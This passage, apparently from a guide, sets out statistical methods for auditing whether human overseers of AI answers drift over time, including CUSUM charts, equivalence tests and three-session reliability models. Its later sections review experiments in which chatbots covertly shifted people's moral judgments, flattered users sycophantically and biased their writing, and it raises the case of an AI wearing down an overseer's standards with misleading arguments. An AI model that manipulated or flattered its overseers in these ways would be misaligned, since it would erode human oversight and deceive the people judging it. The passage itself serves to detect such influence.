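The allowance *k* keeps ordinary fluctuation from building up. It is usually half the shift the auditor wants to detect quickly. She wants to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so *k* is 0.5. Whenever the sum would drop below zero, she sets it to zero so that a few strict early months can't hide later leniency. She raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*, here 5.

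| Month | Cases accepted | Deviation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.8% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 50.4% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 52.4% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 51.6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 53.0% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 52.2% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 53.6% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 52.8% | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 11 | 53.4% | 1.7 | 6.1 (alarm) |

No single month deviates by 1.96 standard deviations, so even uncorrected monthly tests would have found nothing, but the running sum passes 5 in month 11. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect growing strictness, but it stays at zero in this example.

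The chart also gives a rough idea of when the drift began and how large it is. The sum last left zero in month 3, and acceptance has averaged 52.4% since then. If the drift is still growing, the current acceptance rate is probably higher than that average.

The usual measure of a chart's performance is the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. The textbook chapter compares the CUSUM with a chart that raises an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the average. With one value a month, these are the average waiting times:

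| Sudden shift in the team's standard | Single-month alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 1 percentage point (0.5 standard deviations) | 155 months | 38 months |
| 2 points (1 standard deviation) | 44 months | 10 months |
| 4 points (2 standard deviations) | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 6 points (3 standard deviations) | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so factories often run both charts together, and an auditor could do the same. But ten months is still a long time to wait, and most developers wouldn't need false alarms to be as rare as one every 39 years. A lower limit would allow faster detection.

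The table also shows that a wrong baseline can cause a false alarm. If the auditor estimates the team's usual figure at 50% when it is really 51%, the chart will treat the difference as a drift of one point and raise an alarm after about 38 months on average. The CUSUM adds this error again every month, whereas a single comparison includes it only once. The effect of a news story that changes verdicts for half a year builds up in the same way. If there is a comparison group, the auditor can avoid the news story problem by charting the difference between the groups.

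After an alarm, the auditor should look for its cause before anyone retrains the overseers. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested such a chart on hospital records of newborn babies in poor condition. They stress that an alarm doesn't necessarily mean performance has got worse, and that investigators should check the data first. In an audit, a changed form or a mistake in sampling the cases could set off an alarm.

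If the developer retrains the team, the auditor can restart both sums at half the limit instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this shortens the average wait to detect a remaining shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 observations. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, going from one every 465 observations to one every 430.

### When an audit finds no significant change

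An audit can fail to find drift because there is none or because it has too little data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, includes a small audit for drift. Two annotators decided, among other things, whether items from papers were annoying, and each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One annotator kept 67 of the 80 labels. Two of the 13 changes were to "annoying" and none were away from it, which gave a p-value of 0.5 in an exact McNemar test.

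That result is weak evidence of stability, because two changes can never produce a p-value below 0.5. In one group of papers, the same annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The items were in random order, so a different mix of items probably doesn't explain the rise. The study reports this rise alongside the test, but an auditor who looked only at the p-value might have concluded that the annotator's standard was steady.

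To support a claim of stability, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a common version that uses two one-sided tests. The auditor first sets the smallest change that would matter, for example 5 percentage points in either direction. She then tests whether the data rule out a shift of 5 points or more towards acceptance, and whether they rule out one that large towards rejection. If the data rule out both shifts at the 5% level, she can treat the team as stable for practical purposes. She would get the same result by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

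Suppose the team of 20 has a net shift of 0.8 points towards acceptance, with a standard error of 2.1. The 90% interval runs from about −2.7 to 4.3. If the smallest important change is 5 points, the audit has shown stability. If it is 3 points, the audit has shown neither drift nor stability, and the auditor needs more data.

An audit needs many overseers to show that their judgments are stable. To have an 80% chance of showing this when there is no drift, the auditor needs a standard error of at most about a third of the smallest important change. With the assumed fluctuations and no shared events, that requires 32 overseers if the smallest important change is 5 points and 88 if it is 3 points.

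A large audit can also find a change that is real but too small to matter. With 400 overseers, a shift of 1.2 points would have a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.1, which excludes zero, and a 90% interval of 0.4 to 2.0, which lies well within 3 points. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychological study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, calls effects with this combination of results "simply too small to care about".

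The audit's conclusion depends on the limit, so the auditor has to set it before seeing the results. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that studies of back pain commonly use a limit of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. The researchers who studied social norms during the pandemic found no such basis for a limit and chose 0.10 standard deviations. An AI developer that has run the experiment with deliberately shifted ratings doesn't need to rely on a conventional figure.

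An equivalence test covers only the team's average, so a team can pass even if its overseers have changed in opposite directions. The auditor should also check whether individual net shifts are more spread out than in the one-week retest. With ratings on a scale, opposite changes can cancel within one person too. Sgammato and Donoghue (2017), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, found that a t-test, which compares average scores, had little chance of detecting shifts that balanced out across score categories. A test that compared how often markers used each score did detect them.

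### Weighing false alarms against missed drift

The 5% level is only a convention, and a developer can instead choose a threshold by what the two kinds of error would cost. A false alarm costs extra sessions and perhaps an unnecessary retraining course. If the audit misses real drift, the developer may train the next AI system on a standard that nobody chose. The expected cost of an audit is

The expected loss from an audit's errors is *chance of no drift × false alarm rate × loss from a false alarm + chance of drift × miss rate × loss from a miss*.

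Suppose that one audit in ten takes place after a real drift of 6 points, and that the standard error for the team of 20 is 2.1 points. Setting the cost of a false alarm to 1 gives the following results:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Drifts of 6 points missed | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | Expected cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 points (lenient) | 20% | 6% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
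| 4.2 points (usual) | 5% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 5.5 points (strict) | 1% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.83 |

If missing drift is as harmful as raising a false alarm, the strict test does the least harm on average, because drift is rare and most alarms would be false. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the lenient test does the least harm, even though it raises a false alarm in one of every five audits without drift. With these assumptions, the lenient test becomes the best of the three once a miss is about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The developer has to guess how harmful each error is and how likely drift is, but a developer who uses the usual 5% level also relies on such guesses, without stating them.

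The same choice arises with the limit on a CUSUM. The documentation for the statistics program SAS describes setting it by average run length, error probability or cost. Sibanda and Sibanda compared two limits for monitoring babies of first-time mothers. With a limit of 1, the chart would raise a false alarm after 1,730 births on average and detect a real increase of about 50% in poor outcomes after 710. With a limit of 1.5, false alarms would come every 4,420 births, but detection would take 1,300. They chose the lower limit because, with the higher one, the hospital could easily return to its old rate of poor outcomes unnoticed.

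A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive by repeating the audit before retraining the team. Suppose that a shift of at least 2.7 points in June leads only to another audit in July, and that the developer retrains the team only if July differs from March by at least 4.2 points. Both audits use the same March answers, so their errors are related. After accounting for this, the developer would retrain about 2% of teams without drift and miss about 23% of lasting 6-point drifts. A single test with the same 2% false alarm rate would miss 32% of those drifts.

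## Using three or more sessions to separate lasting change from fluctuation

Suppose that overseers rate the same case in March and June, and that the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.66. The ratings may be noisy while the overseers' dispositions have kept their order. Or the ratings may be precise while the dispositions have changed places. As Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, the correlation mixes the two:

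*observed correlation = reliability × stability*.

Reliability is the share of the variation in one session's ratings that comes from lasting dispositions. Stability is the correlation between those dispositions in the two sessions. A correlation of 0.66 between the two sessions' ratings fits a reliability of 0.66 with perfect stability, perfect reliability with a stability of 0.66, or 0.80 for one and 0.825 for the other. The auditor can't tell which combination is right from that correlation alone.

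A third session helps because fluctuation starts afresh each time, while lasting changes accumulate. Fluctuation lowers the correlation between the first and third sessions no more than it lowers the correlation between neighbouring ones. Lasting change lowers it more. The sociologist David Heise turned this into a method in 1969. If reliability is the same in every session, the three correlations are

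*r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2*,

*r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3*,

*r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3*.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

*reliability = r12 × r23 / r13*.

Dividing r13 by this reliability gives the stability over the whole period:

*stability from 1 to 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23)*.

Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, immediately after it, and six months later. The first two scores correlated at only 0.59, which on its own would suggest an unreliable test. But the three correlations together give a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of about 0.3 from the first test to the last. The test was precise, and the participants' ranking had changed, as it would if some learned and remembered more than others.

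Stability in this sense is a correlation, so a shift that everybody shares does not affect it. To detect drift across a whole team, the auditor has to compare the session averages and check whether a shift that appeared in June is still there in September.

### An example with an assumed third correlation

In Study 1b, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants in their retest of sacrificial dilemmas back for a third session, again after six to eight days, and analysed the answers of 241. The average correlation was 0.66 between the first two sessions and 0.74 between the second and third. They don't publish the correlation between the first and third, so the value of 0.65 used here is an assumption. It gives

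*reliability = 0.66 × 0.74 / 0.65 = 0.75*

and

*stability from 1 to 3 = 0.65² / (0.66 × 0.74) = 0.87*.

On these figures, most of the disagreement between sessions is fluctuation, with a modest amount of lasting change. The answer depends heavily on the assumed value:

| Assumed r13 | Reliability | Stability, 1 to 2 | Stability, 2 to 3 | Stability, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
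| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The last row contains a stability of 1.06, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Such a result means that chance has distorted the correlations or one of the method's assumptions is false. Valera got stabilities above 1 from a short attitude scale that 30 high school students filled in three times.

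Small samples make this likely. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that estimates from three sessions can vary greatly between samples, especially when stability is low. For a single dilemma with correlations of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.65 among 241 people, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 1.02 for the overall stability. With 20 overseers, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.4, which is too wide to be useful to the auditor. She can apply the formulas to one overseer by correlating across cases instead of people, but then she needs hundreds of cases.

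### Why the rise from 0.66 to 0.74 is awkward

If reliability is constant, the correlation can rise from 0.66 to 0.74 only if dispositions changed more in the first week than in the second. That is possible, but nothing about the first week explains why they would. It seems more likely that the ratings became more reliable as participants became familiar with the dilemmas. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites a British panel survey in which the reliability of four scales increased over 11 rounds, possibly because people got used to the questions.

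The assumed correlations fit this explanation just as well. If nobody's disposition changes, the correlation between two sessions is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.58, 0.75 and 0.73 then produce correlations of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.65, the same correlations from which Heise's formulas give a stability of 0.87. An auditor could therefore report lasting change when there was none. The reliability estimate of 0.75 is safer, because the first formula gives the middle session's reliability even when the other two sessions have different reliabilities.

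Valera also describes a variant by Wiley and Wiley (1970), which assumes that the amount of error stays constant and lets reliability vary with the spread of people's dispositions. This suits a team whose views are converging or moving apart. It doesn't help if overseers become more careful with practice, because the error then shrinks.

A practice session that the auditor leaves out of the analysis would remove some of the problem, but a fourth session would help more. The auditor could then calculate the reliability of session 2 from sessions 1 to 3, and the reliability of session 3 from sessions 2 to 4. This would let her calculate the stability between sessions 2 and 3 without assuming that they are equally reliable. She would still have to assume that each lasting change builds on the previous disposition and that fluctuations in different sessions are unrelated. According to *Stability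 of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even small departures from the assumed process of change can bias the estimates a lot.

### How many reversals should reverse again

Yes-or-no verdicts allow a simpler test. Suppose that an overseer rejects a certain answer with probability *q* in every session and that her disposition never changes. Her chance of reversing between the first two sessions is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Her chance of reversing and then going back in the third is

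*q²(1 − q) + (1 − q)²q = q(1 − q)*,

which is exactly half as much. This holds for every value of *q*, so it holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases. If there is only fluctuation, about half of all reversals should reverse again.

If an overseer changes 14 of 100 verdicts between March and June through fluctuation alone, the auditor should expect about seven to return to the March verdict in September. If only two do, fluctuation is a poor explanation, since 14 coin tosses give two heads or fewer less than 1% of the time. Unlike the net shift, this test can reveal lasting changes in opposite directions that cancel out. It needs verdicts that changed in both directions, and the gap between June and September shouldn't be much shorter than the gap between March and June, because an overseer who remembers her June answers will repeat them.

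The half-and-half benchmark also helps interpret Study 1b. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know whether participants had changed their judgments for reasons. They argue that a reasoned change should normally last. But the odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were 4.94 times as high for judgments that had reversed between the first two sessions as for those that hadn't (95% interval 3.59–6.85). The researchers take this as evidence that reasons aren't the main explanation for the changes.

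The odds ratio of 4.94 is good evidence that many of the changes were temporary. It doesn't show that nearly all of them were, because some judgments are close calls that keep reversing, and these alone can push the odds ratio well above 1. With overall reversal rates of 14% and then 12%, this odds ratio would mean that about 32% of the judgments that had reversed once reversed again, compared with 9% of the others. If all the reversals were fluctuation, close to 50% should have reversed again, so roughly a third of them may have lasted.

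This estimate is crude because the published odds ratio already adjusts for differences between participants and dilemmas, some people moved to "Neither" instead of going back, and others may have repeated an answer they remembered. The data are public, so anyone could count how many reversals lasted.

### Whether the changes lacked reasons

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also looked for evidence that people changed their judgments for reasons. They measured how open participants were to contrary evidence, how much they enjoyed thinking, and how well they solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. If people mostly changed their judgments after reflection, reflective people should have changed more. Openness didn't predict reversals. People who said they enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more often, and people who solved more puzzles reversed slightly less often. Participants' answers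 to the questions about enjoying thinking were poorly consistent with each other, so that result is weak evidence.

In the third session, they also asked participants whether they had reconsidered the dilemmas. 46.5% said they had thought about them outside the study or discussed them with somebody, and 16.2% said they had changed their minds as a result. The people who said they had changed their minds accounted for 18.8% of the reversals between the first two sessions, hardly more than their share of the sample, so they seem to have reversed about as often as everyone else. The share of reversals that came from reconsidering may be even lower than 18.8%, because that figure includes these people's reversals on dilemmas they hadn't reconsidered.

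However, the questions covered only thought and discussion *outside* the study. A participant might reread the surgeon dilemma during a session, notice a consideration she had missed and change her verdict. She could still truthfully answer "no" to both questions. A week later, she might notice a different consideration and change her verdict again. Study 1b therefore gives fairly good evidence that few changes came from reflection between sessions, but it doesn't show that the changes lacked reasons.

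### Settled dispositions and active updating

Sociologists face the same problem with opinion surveys. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how people answer a repeated question. Under active updating, a person adjusts her last answer, and the adjustment carries over to later ones. Under settled dispositions, current events may push her away from her usual answer, but she tends to return to it.

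The accounts predict different third answers. Suppose that an overseer rates the harmfulness of an answer 70 in March and 40 in June. If she has updated, the best guess for September is 40. If she has a settled disposition, both earlier ratings are equally informative, and the best guess is their average, 55. Kiley and Vaisey let the data choose between these extremes:

*third answer = constant + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)*.

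A φ of 0.5 means the first two answers are equally useful for predicting the third, as we would expect if people's dispositions are settled. A φ close to 1 means only the second answer helps predict the third. β measures how predictable people are overall.

Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. They found no sign of lasting change in the answers to about 40% of the questions, and only weak signs for most of the others. Opinions on gay rights were an exception, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on the issue. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in private attitudes.

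The paper reports three weaknesses in its method. Measurement error looks the same as temporary change and pulls φ towards 0.5, so people who are updating can look settled if their answers are noisy. A few people who make large lasting changes can raise φ even if most people make none. A shift that affects everybody equally is absorbed by the constant, so this method, like Heise's, misses drift shared by a whole team.

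A noisy first session can cause the opposite error. With the assumed correlations for the sacrificial dilemmas, φ would be about 0.66, which looks like some updating. But reliabilities of 0.58, 0.75 and 0.73 in the three sessions would produce the same value without any lasting change.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every group for only three questions. One was whether there was a gun in the home, which suggests the method works, because a gun stays there until someone gets rid of it. The method can detect whether some people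 made lasting changes, but not how many did.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that this work relied on short surveys, while longer ones show that attitudes change after major life events. Using six long-running surveys, Lersch found strong evidence that individuals change in lasting ways, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. He also found substantial fluctuation from year to year.

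Both sides agree that over a few years, most of the movement in an adult's answers is temporary, and that lasting change is real but slow. So when a single overseer changes an answer, it is reasonable to start by assuming the change is fluctuation. The same findings are weaker evidence that a team hasn't drifted, because they come from survey respondents, who don't spend their working days reading thousands of AI answers.

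### Changes in how people decide

Lasting change might show more clearly in how a person weighs considerations than in any one verdict. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session's kidney choices and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement beyond chance fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the rank correlation was −0.12).

The trend is probably not due to chance. The numbers of people who completed three, four and five sessions imply nearly 2,700 pairs of sessions. Many of these pairs come from the same people, but a correlation of −0.12 would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each of the 404 participants counted only once. The correlation is very weak, though. Squaring it suggests that the time between sessions accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement, so knowing that time is almost useless for predicting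 whether a particular person has changed.

Lower agreement over longer gaps also needn't reflect a gradual change of mind. The longest gaps tend to involve the earliest sessions. If people were still learning the task at the start, those sessions would agree less well with all the others, and agreement would seem to fall with time. A better test would compare the agreement between sessions 2 and 3 with the agreement between sessions 2 and 5. All the sessions took place within about two weeks, so extending the trend to three months would be guesswork.

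Another result is much weaker evidence of lasting change than it looks. Among the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, the total change in the weights they gave to the patients' features rose steeply from session to session (a correlation of 0.74). This measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall, and it would rise steadily even for someone whose weights fluctuated around a fixed average. To detect a lasting change, an auditor should compare each session's weights directly with those of the first.

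### Splitting a change into noise and updating

If an auditor knows how reliable the answers are in the short term, she can estimate how much of a longer-term change is noise. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Person, Different Advice* with a question about how much financial risk people will take. In a survey of 3,712 American households, 41% chose a different answer from the four options two years later, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. In a laboratory study with a six-month gap, one risk rating had a correlation of 0.57, and measures of this kind averaged 0.68.

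The variance of the change between two sessions is proportional to 1 minus their correlation, so

*share of change due to noise = (1 − short-term reliability) / (1 − long-term correlation)*.

Noise accounts for 81% of the change if reliability is 0.57 (0.43 / 0.53) and 60% if it is 0.68, so Bakshi and colleagues attribute 60–80% of the change to noise and the rest to real updating. The interviews took place in 2007 and 2009, before and after the financial crisis, so some people had good reason to become more cautious.

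The split relies on data from different people who answered different questions. The American survey offered four answers, while the laboratory rating ran from 0 to 10, and having fewer options usually lowers a correlation. When Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for this, the two-year correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.56. By the same arithmetic, noise would then account for between 73% and 98% of the change, so there could be almost no real updating.

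An auditor can separate lasting change from fluctuation by asking the same overseers about the same cases twice in March, a week apart, and again in June. If the ratings correlate at 0.75 over the week and 0.65 over the three months, noise accounts for 71% of the variance of the longer-term change (0.25 / 0.35). The other 29% reflects lasting change, or at least change that lasts longer than a week's fluctuation. If some overseers really changed their minds within the week, the share due to noise is lower.

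### Lasting changes and the reasons for them

Suppose one overseer now accepts the answer about self-harm because she has learned that the information is easy to find, and another accepts it because misleading justifications have worn down her concern. Both will probably give the same verdict in September and again in December, so the auditor can't tell from persistence which overseer had a good reason. A temporary change can also have a good reason, since a sound argument may persuade an overseer who later forgets it.

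To learn more, the auditor has to ask for reasons. In a simulation, Bakshi and colleagues had language models advise people on how much of their savings to put into shares. When a client's answer about risk differed from their previous one, the advice moved by 33.5 percentage points on average. If the adviser asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice still changed fully. A general warning that such answers are unreliable worked much less well because it roughly halved the response to both mistakes and deliberate changes.

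Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this was a best case, because they wrote the clients' replies themselves and made them unambiguous. An overseer may not know why her verdict changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research showing that people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions, and some participants in their own study reported changing their minds even though none of their ratings had changed. If the auditor shows an overseer her two conflicting verdicts and asks for an explanation, she may make one up to seem consistent.

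It is better for the overseer to record a short reason after each repeat case in every session, before she knows whether her verdict has changed. Someone who can't see the dates or verdicts can then check whether her reasons changed too. If the overseer mentioned the risk to the reader in March and the public availability of the information in June, the auditor has a specific explanation to test.

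The auditor can test the overseer's stated reason with new cases. An overseer who accepts the self-harm answer because the information is easy to find should reject a similar answer containing hard-to-find information. If she accepts both, her stated reason probably doesn't explain her verdicts. If she accepts only the first, it probably does, but it could still be a bad reason, or one she adopted from the AI system without checking. The auditor can search the system's past answers for the same argument. Finding it would suggest where the overseer got it, but somebody would still have to check whether the argument is sound.

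## Whether shifts caused by AI are large enough to detect

In experiments, AI systems have changed people's judgments by amounts that an auditor would mostly detect in a team but miss in a single overseer. With 50 repeat cases in one session each month and the session effects assumed earlier, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1 point on a seven-point scale in one overseer, or 0.23 points in a team of 20 (1.01 / √20). For the same chance with yes-or-no verdicts, the net shift must be about 27 percentage points for one overseer or 6 for the team.

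### A chatbot that argued against the first rating

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

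For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for example by mentioning the pressure the person was under, and for strictness if the rating was below 5, for example by mentioning foreseeable harm. For the other four events, the chatbot talked about harmless topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the events again.

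| Conversation | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These averages are a better guide than the published effect sizes, which are slightly inconsistent. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. The immediate shifts of 1.25 and 0.50 points on the nine-point scale correspond to 0.94 and 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, if people spread their ratings over both scales in the same way.

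### How much of it was regression to the mean

The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and regression to the mean would do the same. The participants' average first rating was 6.06. If two ratings of the same event correlate at 0.66, as they did for the sacrificial dilemmas after a week, the usual formula predicts that without any persuasion the low ratings would rise to 4.17 and the high ratings would fall to 7.00. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, regression would account for nearly all of the shift towards leniency and about four-fifths of the shift towards strictness.

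The calculation probably overstates regression to the mean in the immediate ratings. People who rate an event twice within minutes remember their first answer, so the correlation between the two ratings should be higher. With a correlation of 0.9, regression alone would give ratings of 3.48 and 7.34, leaving shifts of 0.96 and 0.36 points attributable to the chatbot. The calculation also assumes that all events have the same average rating, but each rating should regress towards the average for its own event. The eight events had similar averages in a pilot study, so this may matter little.

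Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and say their analysis rules it out. They split the events with harmless conversations into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither set of ratings changed reliably over five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued against did. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and marginal for leniency (p = 0.045). This is fairly good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, though the groups were small.

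The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the follow-up, the high ratings in the control condition had fallen too (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. The ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady over the same two weeks, and the researchers conclude from this that the persuasion persisted. But those ratings could hold steady even if the chatbot made no lasting difference. Suppose two ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one to 7.0, where it stays, while the other stays at 7.5 at first and then regresses to 7.0. After two weeks, the two ratings are the same. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare the change from first rating to follow-up in both conditions, but their check starts from the second rating.

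Their main comparison at follow-up can't separate the chatbot's effect from regression to the mean either. Its index counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for the discussed events, but only upward movement as positive for the control events. Regression therefore raises the index for the discussed events and largely cancels out for the control events.

Thinking about an event for five minutes might also make an extreme rating milder, whatever the chatbot argues. Participants in the control condition talked about pets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the extra thinking.

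An auditor who looked only at average ratings would have missed these shifts even if persuasion caused all of them. An average of 6.06 implies that, ignoring ratings of exactly 5, roughly a third of the first ratings were low and two-thirds were high. The rises and falls nearly cancel, leaving a net change of about 0.08 points. The spread of all the ratings would be more informative, because a push towards the middle narrows it. Regression to the mean alone leaves the spread about the same, since some moderate ratings become more extreme by chance.

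### Assigning the direction at random

Regression to the mean can't explain a difference between groups if researchers choose the direction of persuasion at random. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 participants to a chatbot that argued either from moral rules and duties or from the best overall outcome. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

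In ten of the dilemmas, breaking a moral rule leads to a better outcome. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify it, so breaking the rule is wrong under both moral theories. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma gives separate scores for concern with rules and concern with outcomes. The scores are relative and average near zero.

The chatbot that argued from rules raised the rules score from −0.23 to 0.60, and two weeks later it was still 0.37. The chatbot that argued from outcomes raised the outcomes score from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was still 0.44 at follow-up. In each group, the other score hardly changed. Practice with the dilemmas would have affected both groups alike, so it can't explain why they moved in different directions.

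The scores that hardly changed on average give a rough noise floor for this test. In the group with the rule-based chatbot, the outcomes score fell by 0.16, with an F statistic of 2.08 for 60 people. This implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of

*0.16 × √60 / √2.08 = 0.86*.

The other three comparisons of this kind give 0.91 to 1.02, for an average of about 0.93. One person's score would therefore have to change by about 1.8 (1.96 × 0.93) to stand out from ordinary fluctuation. The average shift right after the conversations was less than half that, so an auditor who tested one of these participants would usually not have detected a shift. For the average score of 20 people, the threshold is 0.41, and even the shifts that remained after two weeks (0.60 and 0.68) exceed it.

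Some of those two-week shifts may reflect memory. Participants gave their second verdicts right after discussing each dilemma, and at follow-up some may have repeated the verdict they remembered, even though they no longer found the argument convincing. Asking participants about new dilemmas of the same kind would have tested this.

### Moral advice from ChatGPT

A few sentences of advice can be enough to change people's moral verdicts. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), participants read an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judged a trolley dilemma. The advice affected judgments in both the version where someone diverts the trolley and the footbridge version, where it changed the majority's verdict. Its influence was about the same whether participants thought it came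 from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor.

The analysis covers only the 41% of participants (767 of 1,851) who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. People who paid less attention may have been less affected. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, but not how far each moved them from their own view.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared people who received similar advice with 111 people who received none. Without advice, 50.5% thought it right to divert the trolley and 22.5% to push the person. Advice changed verdicts on the diversion but had no detectable effect on the push. The published statistics imply a shift of about 15 percentage points in each direction on the diversion, if the four groups that received advice on it were equally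 far from the group without advice.

The footbridge result doesn't show that strong moral reactions protect people from advice. Each of Ikeda's groups had about 113 people, so differences of up to about 11 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. That is well above the 6 points that an audit of 20 overseers could detect.

Most people don't notice this influence. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% said they would have given the same verdict without the advice, but the verdicts they said they would have given also depended on the advice they had read. So an auditor can't rely on overseers to report a system's influence on them. Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the persuasion, but only because participants found the persuasive and harmless conversations equally likeable and convincing. The researchers didn't ask whether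 anyone had noticed an attempt to change their mind.

### Flattery

An AI system can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most outside readers thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

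On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. These are differences between groups, not changes within a person, so some of the gap may have come from the other answers making people more self-critical.

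An overseer usually judges other people's questions, so she has less reason to welcome flattery. But if an AI system helps her with the work and praises her verdicts, she may become surer of them. An auditor who counts only reversals would miss this, because the overseer's ratings would move away from the midpoint without crossing it.

Warning overseers about an AI might not reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 participants were to discuss a dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, some of them under a banner warning about sycophancy or its harms. According to the title, the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. A different kind of warning seems to work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144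 Americans, people were less persuaded about economic policy after reading that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. If a developer warns overseers between March and June, the warning itself could therefore change their judgments.

### Suggestions while writing

Using a writing assistant is closer to an overseer's ordinary work, because the user is busy with a task and nobody is openly arguing with her. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text for one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested whether such assistants also shift attitudes on other issues, in later experiments with 2,582 people. These issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News'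 *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

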